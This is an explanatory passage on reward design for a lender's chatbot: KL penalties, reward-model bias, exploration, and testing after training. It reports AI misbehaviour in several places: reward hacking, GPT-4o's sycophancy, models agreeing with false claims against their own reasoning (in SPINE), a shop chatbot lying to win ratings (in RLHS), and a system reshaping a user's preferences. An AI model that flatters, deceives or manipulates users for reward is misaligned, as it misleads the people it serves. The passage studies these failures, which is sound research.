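A decision forces a trade-off, but people may not have had that trade-off in mind before they were surveyed. Money isn't a neutral unit either, because what people will pay depends on what they have. A reward based on willingness to pay could therefore count a rich passenger's comfort for more than a poor pedestrian's. A weight is better understood as a decision that people make for one purpose, and they may want a different weight for another purpose.

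A designer can preserve some of the uncertainty by keeping a range of weights. The hospital's policy P was better than policy Q when years gained had a weight above 0.75. If Ines can say only that her weight is between 0.3 and 0.6, Q is better throughout that range, so the program can choose it for her. If her range is 0.7 to 0.8, the program should ask her to choose, because the better policy depends on which side of 0.75 her weight falls. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list such ranges among the alternatives to a single number.

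The proposal about social roles fits well with written principles. A good loan adviser would tell a borrower about the hardship scheme even if she asked only for a payment link, and the lender can write that down without first working out everything she prefers. But if engineers then use reinforcement learning, the grader still has to give each reply a score. When one reply is more honest and another is kinder, the scores will rank them even if nobody at the lender has considered which should rank higher.

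## Keeping old behaviour from returning during training

A lender can write a reward that favours explaining its hardship scheme to borrowers who miss a payment, and still end up with a chatbot that sends most of them only a payment link. This can happen because training starts from an existing model, and the usual method deliberately preserves some of that model's behaviour. The reward model may also have similar biases from its own earlier training. Some actions are also too rare in the data for training to estimate their value.

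### The pull of the reference policy

When engineers train a language model on a reward, they normally subtract a penalty for straying from the reference policy. If $r(y)$ is the reward for a reply $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives it, training maximises

$$E[r(y)] - \beta\,E\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where both averages are over the replies of the model in training. The second average is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the old one.

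*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective in a few lines. Setting the derivative for each reply to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives $\ln\pi = \ln\pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta$ plus a constant. Therefore

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies the old probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, so the old habits remain in the result.

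Suppose the lender's old chatbot sends only the link in nine replies out of ten and also explains the scheme in the tenth. The new reward scores the fuller reply one point higher. After training, the odds of the bare link against the fuller reply are $9 \times e^{-1/\beta}$ to 1.

| $\beta$ | Share of replies with only the link |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.46 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 14% |

The trained chatbot sends only the link half the time at $\beta = 1/\ln 9$, or about 0.46. Stronger habits persist at lower values of $\beta$. If the old chatbot had sent only the link 99 times out of 100, the trained one would still do so 64 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.25$.

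*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained model inherits the reference policy's bias even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family doesn't prevent this. If the reference policy never gives a certain reply, no finite reward can make the trained model give it.

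The lender can detect this problem by training at two values of $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ makes the fuller reply more common if the penalty is suppressing it, but makes the bare link even more common if the reward model scores the link higher.

### Why engineers keep the penalty

Setting $\beta$ close to zero can suppress old behaviour, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Suppose the old chatbot produces a certain garbled reply once in 10,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it three points above the good reply. The trained chatbot then gives about one garbled reply for every 50 good ones at $\beta = 1$, but about 160 garbled replies for every good one at $\beta = 0.25$.

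*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the reference policy also contains skills the lender wants to keep, such as fluency and following instructions. Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for variety that did not use the reference policy. One small model, OPT-1.3B, stopped producing natural text. Its perplexity, a measure on which fluent text scores low, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the normal penalty. The larger Llama-2-7B was affected much less, with a perplexity of 7.2 under the bonus and 5.5 under the penalty.

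With neither a penalty nor a bonus for variety, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse, because minority preferences disappear. If 51 per cent of people prefer coffee to tea, a chatbot asked to suggest a drink would always suggest coffee. Giving everyone the same answer is a fault in matters of taste, but it is what the lender wants if it has decided that every borrower in arrears should hear about the scheme.

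The penalty does not reliably protect variety either. In the lender's example, a chatbot that always explained the scheme would incur a penalty of $\beta\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30\beta$, while one that always sent the bare link would incur only $\beta\ln(1/0.9) = 0.11\beta$. The penalty for abandoning the old habit is therefore about 22 times as large as the penalty for making it universal. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the penalty discourages replies the reference policy rarely gives, but not the loss of replies it does give. A model can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference policy already used them.

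### Ways to loosen the old habit

Xiao and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the usual penalty only for replies that are very unlikely under the reference policy. The other replies get the bonus for variety. This reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model's preferences by 29 per cent for Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B.

They aim for a model that gives each answer in proportion to people's preferences, which may not be what a designer wants. With a one-point gap between the two replies, the model would still reply with the bare link 27 per cent of the time, however common that reply had been before. The usual penalty would also still apply to a good reply that the old chatbot almost never gave.

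Engineers can instead move the reference policy in stages. They train with a strong penalty, make the result the new reference policy and repeat. At $\beta = 1$, the bare link's share would fall from 90 per cent to 77, then 55, then 31. In theory, a single round with $\beta$ set to one-third would also reach 31 per cent. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resetting the reference policy worked better in practice than starting with a lower $\beta$ or lowering it gradually. Its explanation is that each reset keeps the model close to replies that the reward model judges accurately. Training for longer between resets improved the results further but used more computing power.

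A more direct remedy is to change the habit before reward training begins. Engineers can do this with supervised fine-tuning, which is still imitation learning, but the model now imitates replies the lender has chosen. If fine-tuning lowers the bare link's share to 50 per cent, reward training at $\beta = 1$ then lowers it to 27 per cent, compared with 77 per cent without fine-tuning.

Experiments suggest that this stage matters a great deal. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that language models took on subjects such as immigration and abortion during training. Fine-tuning on real chatbot conversations made one Llama model's answers on immigration more neutral by 38 percentage points, and most of this change came in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on a synthetic dataset instead made its answers 15 points more supportive of immigration.

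Bhatia and colleagues then trained models on a popular set of comparisons, using three methods. Across three subjects, most of the measured shifts in the models' positions were 10 points or less, and the largest was 27. They attribute the small shifts mainly to the comparisons, whose preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When they built comparisons with a clear difference in values, training did change the models' positions. A lender should therefore check that its comparisons compare the bare link with the fuller reply before blaming the penalty.

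Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how to remove a preference a model already has. They used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They fine-tuned eleven copies of a Llama model on mixtures that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers, then trained each copy again on new mixtures.

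A second round of supervised fine-tuning could make every copy agree equally with both parties, using a mixture that was always between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic. Direct preference optimisation learns from comparisons without a separate reward model but still uses a reference policy. With this method, a balanced mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. For some copies, no mixture restored the balance when the training included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several sampled answers.

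Fine-tuning requires work to prepare examples, and it was also among the methods that most exaggerated the majority view in the data. For example, a model trained on 70 per cent Democratic answers would side with Democrats more than 70 per cent of the time. Asking the model to reason before answering reduced this effect. The exaggeration is a problem for a designer who wants to represent a divided public, though not for a lender that wants the fuller reply every time.

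### What reward models absorb from their base models

Engineers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much of the original model carries over into the reward model. The study covered ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. Each model scored every item in its vocabulary as an answer to each of 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

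The researchers then used psychologists' word lists to see which values scored highly. Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Gemma-based model included five words about relationships and none about achievement. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 words about relationships and 2.33 about achievement.

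These public models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models. Each pair used identical comparisons and settings, with one model built on Gemma and the other on Llama. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed in the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The researchers also trained models on subsets of a second dataset, in several sizes, and the results suggested that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

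Even that did not always remove the differences. Reward models built on Qwen, another family of language models, still differed from the other two after training on 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Gemma and Llama models still differed from each other after more than 630,000, although that team used a technique that preserves more of the base model.

One-word answers are very different from advice to a borrower, and the researchers' own reward models were small. But the researchers found the same split in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama assigned to words before any reward training, which supports their claim about where the split comes from. The gap tended to be bigger between larger versions of the two families.

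Reward models may also favour text from their own base model or a related one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that they rank such text slightly higher than other reward models do. *One Bias After Another* (2026) advises engineers to consider this when they choose a reward model for a policy. It also cites earlier work that found better training results when the two models share a base, which gives engineers a reason to pair them that way. Both models could then bring the same bias into training.

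A small bias in the reward can have a large effect when the reference policy is biased the same way. Suppose the reward model scores the fuller reply half a point above the bare link when the gap should be a whole point. At $\beta = 0.25$, 55 per cent of replies would still be bare links, instead of 14 per cent.

The lender can look for this problem by training two reward models from different base models on the same comparisons. Where their scores disagree, the comparisons have not determined the answer and the base models are probably influencing it. This test will miss any prejudice that both base models learned from similar text.

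The remedy is to collect more comparisons, especially of the kinds of reply the models disagree on. At one minute each, 100,000 comparisons would take almost 1,700 hours. A targeted set might be much smaller, but Christian and colleagues did not test one. Designers avoid the problem when they can write a formula, as with rides to court.

### Actions that nobody tried

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a reply only after the model has produced it. If the old chatbot explains the scheme once in 100 replies and engineers sample eight replies to each request, about 92 per cent of the batches will contain no explanation. Liu and colleagues note that GRPO learns less when the sampled answers are alike, because their rewards differ less.

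Engineers can add examples of a missing reply by hand, but they cannot know whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. This selective labels problem can perpetuate itself once software makes the decisions. If the software approves only applicants with high predicted repayment, it gets repayment data only on people like those it already approves, so nothing corrects a mistaken low estimate for anyone else.

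Computer scientists describe this as a choice between exploitation (taking the action that looks best now) and exploration (trying an uncertain action partly to learn from it). In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) applied the idea to 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science at a large American company. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants after reading their applications, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

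Li and colleagues built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. One ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted chance of a hire} + 1.96 \times \text{uncertainty}.$$

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose characteristics are unusual in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and another has 0.25 with an uncertainty of 0.06. Their scores are 0.34 and 0.37, so the second gets the interview. If interviews with people similar to the second applicant later reduce the uncertainty to 0.02 without changing the prediction, the score falls to 0.29 and applicants like the first rank higher.

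Both algorithms started with data from 2016 and 2017. The researchers tested them on applications from January 2018 to April 2019 and updated them after every 100 applicants.

| | Recruiters | Prediction only | With exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviews that lead to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

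The exploring algorithm had no instruction to increase diversity. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from its data, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters' figure, and the hiring rate fell slightly. They also combined the prediction-only algorithm with a quota that matched the applicant pool. The combination had a hiring rate of only about 10 per cent, which they say is because the quota required a fixed number of people from each group in every small batch, however strong the applicants were.

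### Estimating hires that never happened

The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because many of the applicants they chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues checked these estimates in three ways.

The first comparison included only applicants whom the company had interviewed. Those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to get the job, while scores from a model of the recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship with hiring. But recruiters might have been good at rejecting hopeless applicants before the interview, and this comparison would not show that.

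The researchers therefore used reweighting to estimate the rates in the table. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants of a certain kind, each of those interviews counts 20 times, to represent the others. This works only if recruiters did not choose applicants using information missing from the data. This assumption is plausible here because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond a standard online form.

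The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the third check compared strict recruiters with lenient ones, as the bail study did with judges. The people chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that strict recruiters had no better insight. Among applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, those with high exploration scores were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

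Together these checks are good evidence that the company was overlooking strong applicants, but weaker evidence about what exploration would do over several years. The algorithms could learn only from applicants they selected whom the company had also interviewed. If the exploring algorithm selected 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, it learned from only those five, so it stayed uncertain for longer and kept giving large exploration bonuses. A live system might therefore settle on a Black and Hispanic share below 24.3 per cent, although the share showed no clear decline during the test.

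Neither algorithm visibly improved over those 16 months. To study learning, Li and colleagues simulated a steady rise in the hiring rate of Black applicants. The exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the other.

Exploration also does not correct a biased label. The label is the hiring decision made by the company's managers, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may be biased. In simulations where a minority group's hiring rate fell, the exploring algorithm chose far fewer people from that group. It would do the same if the rate fell because of managers' prejudice. Job performance would be a better test, but only 296 people in the training data had performance ratings.

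For a lender, the warning sign is a low estimate based on very few cases. If 8 out of 10 borrowers with career breaks repaid, the 80 per cent rate is below the lender's break-even point of 83 per cent, but its standard error is about 13 percentage points. Fifty more loans would make the estimate much more reliable. If the true rate is 80 per cent, the lender would lose about as much on those loans as it earns on ten repaid loans. If it is 90 per cent, the lender would make a profit and could approve similar applicants in future.

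Exploration can also harm the people involved. An applicant who interviews unsuccessfully loses an afternoon, but a default can damage a borrower's credit record for years. The lender should therefore limit the number of exploratory loans, start with small amounts and decide in advance how to treat borrowers who cannot repay.

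## Testing the trained system and revising the objective

After training, the lender's chatbot scores well on its reward. This shows that training worked, but the reward itself may be wrong. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which results on both the reward and the designers' true aim improved for a while, then results on the true aim suddenly collapsed as the reward kept rising. They also cite a study that trained systems on deliberately imperfect rewards in nine settings and found that a higher reward led to worse results in five. The lender therefore also needs evidence other than the reward, since it would not notice such a failure by watching the reward alone.

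### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice.

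OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and said that changes to memory and the training data may have contributed.

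This can happen without any change to the main signal. In an invented example, someone shows the chatbot a bad business plan. Honest criticism scores 1 point higher than praise on the main signal and 1.5 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 20 per cent of the weight, criticism leads by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.5$. If it has 50 per cent, praise leads by 0.25.

Users give a thumbs up before they have acted on the advice, so the rating can't reflect how the advice turned out, such as whether a business failed. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the new thumbs-up signal worked against that stated value, and three kinds of test failed to stop the release.

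| Test | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It relied on thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |

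The user trial had much the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied on people's early reactions. OpenAI later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and hands-on testing, and to publish known limitations with each update. This account is OpenAI's own, and outsiders cannot check its explanation because it did not publish the weights of its reward signals.

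### Flattery in newer models

Open praise seems to have become less common in OpenAI's later models. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites an experiment that scored open praise on a scale up to 3. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 averaged 0.78.

Klem and Peters looked for subtler kinds of sycophancy in four newer models. In one test, they took 1,000 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and gave each model the two sides in separate conversations. A model that clears both people has contradicted itself to please them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 82.3 per cent of cases through the interface for software developers and in 43 per cent through the consumer website.

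This model was an exception, as sycophancy was generally more common on the consumer websites than through the developers' interface. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times as high on the website, enough to raise a rate of 50 per cent to 88 per cent. Most research uses the developers' interface, so it may understate how much sycophancy the public sees. The lender should therefore test its chatbot in the app that borrowers will use.

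Long conversations make the problem worse. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked models 100 questions that contained a false claim and 100 that contained a stereotype. Another language model played a user who kept disagreeing with the correct answer. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the false claim or stereotype as a general truth.

| Model | False claims, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
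|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include 2 to 8 questions per model in which the model failed to correct the claim at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own result, although its verdicts matched a human's on 88 of 100 sampled turns. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, but even the five-turn figures are high.

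For models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the failures they analysed. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, although it described agreeing as a lie in its reasoning. Teaching such a model more facts would not solve the problem.

Newer versions of a model are not reliably better. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Google's Gemini models on their responses to users who asked for praise of their abilities, with higher scores for more flattery. The Flash model's score rose from 2.77 in generation 2.0 to 3.66 in generation 2.5, then fell to 2.64 in generation 3.0. A lender that builds its chatbot on another company's model should repeat its tests after every update.

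### Feedback after the consequences are known

Ratings would be more informative if people gave them after seeing how the advice turned out, but waiting months for each rating is impractical during training. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the consequences before asking for a rating.

The main setting was an online shop. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and has to ask a chatbot about three models, none of which has it. A suitable television is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing. If it falsely claims that one television is suitable and she is 90 per cent sure this is true, she expects a benefit of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. She would therefore rate the lie higher than the truth if asked immediately, but lower once she learned that her purchase was worth −1.

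The chatbot can influence the customer's immediate rating by changing what they believe, but the outcome depends on the television itself. Liang and colleagues argue that feedback based on outcomes keeps this advantage even if a simulator sometimes gets them wrong, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes.

In one study, researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots. A larger model played the customers and simulated what happened to them. When the customers rated the chatbot immediately, their ratings rose during training while their actual benefit fell below zero. When they learned whether the product met their requirement before giving a rating, both ratings and benefit rose.

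The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who each used one of them in one of ten shopping scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

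A trial based on early reactions would have shown almost no difference between the two chatbots. The improvement extended only weakly to flattery in general. On a standard test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the version trained with hindsight scored 0.667.

Language models gave all the ratings used in training, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with human raters. The consequences were also simple, since a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need a more elaborate simulation. A borrower can default on a loan after three years because she lost her job, which has little to do with the advice she got about the loan.

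The method can also miss harm to people who turn down a good option. Customers in the human study who bought nothing received no new information, so their later ratings could not penalise a chatbot that had put them off a suitable television. The lender has the same problem with applicants it refuses. If its simulator learned from old files that wrongly linked career breaks to default, the simulated consequences would reintroduce that prejudice into training.

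### When the system changes what people want

Relying on hindsight also assumes that the person looking back still wants what she wanted before. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens when a system can change what a person wants. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and gives the first one a value of −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original views.

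Suppose showing nothing is always worth 0 and the system chooses what to show Bob once a day for ten days. If it adds up his reactions as they happen, showing conspiracy theories every day scores $-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$. The system gets a higher score by changing Bob than by respecting his wishes. Bob's later reactions are sincere, so more honest ratings would not help. A feed that learns to maximise engagement over time has much the same objective.

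| Whose judgement counts | Conspiracy theories every day | None | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | 800 | 0 | Every day |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 | None |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 0 | Every day |
| An informed Bob | Depends on what he would think | 0 | Depends on what he would think |

Using Bob's original views protects him here, but it would also lock in whatever he believed at the start. If he had begun as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and draw him back if he began to lose interest. Following his original wishes could also make him unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

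People can often judge an experience better once it is over, which is a reason to use Bob's later views. But by then the system has shaped those views. Bob now approves even of the first conspiracy theory, so the system is not penalised for changing him. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual training of chatbots resembles this, because people rate a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them.

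An informed Bob's preferences come closest to considered values. But designers must decide what counts as informed, and the Bob who has read all the conspiracy theories will think he is informed. Designers can't settle this from the numbers, because the same numbers could describe a child who hates books until a patient teacher changes her mind, an influence most people would welcome. Following an informed preference can also change the person who holds it, as the poet's case shows.

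A stricter rule is to accept only systems that every possible version of Bob would prefer to having no system. It would forbid conspiracy theories because the original Bob objects to them. It might also prevent a tutor or a therapy chatbot from doing anything useful, since these exist partly to change people. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious. Their examples, which are invented and assume the designer knows everyone's preferences, show that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

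This makes the answers the lender collected before launch more valuable, because its chatbot could not have influenced them. Borrowers should be free to change their minds, but the lender can compare their later answers with the earlier ones and look into any large change.

### A test procedure

The lender can combine these lessons in five checks, each aimed at a different failure. It can do some of the work before release and the rest in a limited trial.

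1. Ask the people it consulted new questions, as the heart study did, and see how many answers the reward predicts. This would reveal a reward that misrepresents their values. The lender should also repeat some old questions, to see how many of the errors could come from unsettled answers.
2. Report the result for each stated value next to current practice, in ordinary units. For example, the lender could report how many borrowers heard about the hardship scheme, how many cleared their arrears and how much interest they paid. This would reveal a value that the system sacrificed to raise its total score. The list should include things that the reward leaves out, such as complaints.
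3. Divide every result by group, which would reveal harm hidden by an average. Suppose 60 per cent of borrowers used to clear their arrears. With the chatbot, the figure rises to 68 per cent among 900 borrowers without career breaks and falls to 48 per cent among 100 with them. The overall figure rises to 66 per cent, although the chatbot has made things worse for the smaller group.
4. Survey borrowers again after they have seen the outcomes, perhaps six months later. A large fall in approval would show that the early ratings were misleading. The lender should also survey a randomly chosen group that kept the old service. If only the chatbot's users have come to want bigger loans, the chatbot has probably influenced them, and the lender should ask for their reasons and check whether their debts have grown.
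5. Publish the objective and every change to it. This would reveal an objective that has gradually moved away from what people agreed to.

The checks that use results need enough people to be reliable. With only 100 borrowers in a group, a fall from 60 to 55 per cent could easily be due to chance. These checks also need the random comparison group, because arrears might rise in a recession whatever the chatbot does.

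### Keeping a record and reopening the objective

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) give a detailed model for the public record in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. The six parts of a Reward Report cover the system's basic details, what it optimises and why, whom it affects, how it works, how its designers tested it and how they will maintain it. An earlier proposal, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presented the reports as documents that designers write before deployment. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues also want designers to update them afterwards and log each change and the reason for it. They intend the reports to cover systems that don't use reinforcement learning too. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) makes the same case for any system that uses data from its surroundings to pursue a goal its designers set.

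In the reports, designers separate the measures in the reward from those they only monitor, such as differences between demographic groups, and must explain why they left the latter out of the reward. They also name events that will prompt them to revisit the report, such as a measure crossing a safety threshold or a request from a group with the power to demand an audit. For BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 to learn from its users' feedback, Gilbert and colleagues ask how often Meta will retrain it, what output would make the designers take it offline and who can veto its public use.

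A report like this might have helped with the GPT-4o update by putting the new thumbs signal, the reason for adding it and the Model Spec's warning about sycophancy in one document. But OpenAI's staff already knew about the signal and the testers' doubts, so better records alone might not have changed the decision. A rule delaying release until someone had investigated such doubts would have been more effective. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate their proposal with several systems but don't test whether the reports improve decisions, and a company could fill one in with vague answers.

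Designers should expect to revise the objective. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. But a bad result isn't always caused by the objective. If the chatbot scores poorly on its own reward, the lender should first look for a fault in the training. If it scores well and borrowers dislike the results, the reward needs to change. If the borrowers the lender consulted are happy but another group is worse off, the lender probably consulted too few kinds of people. If borrowers' values have changed, the lender should find out whether the chatbot changed them before adopting the new ones.

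Reopening the objective too readily is also risky, because a lender could keep adjusting it until the results suited its own interests. The lender should therefore publish its thresholds for reopening it before launch. For example, it could promise a review if approval falls by more than 10 percentage points between the early ratings and the later survey, or if any group clears its arrears less often than under the old service and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Borrowers could then hold the lender to a review even when the lender's own figures looked good.
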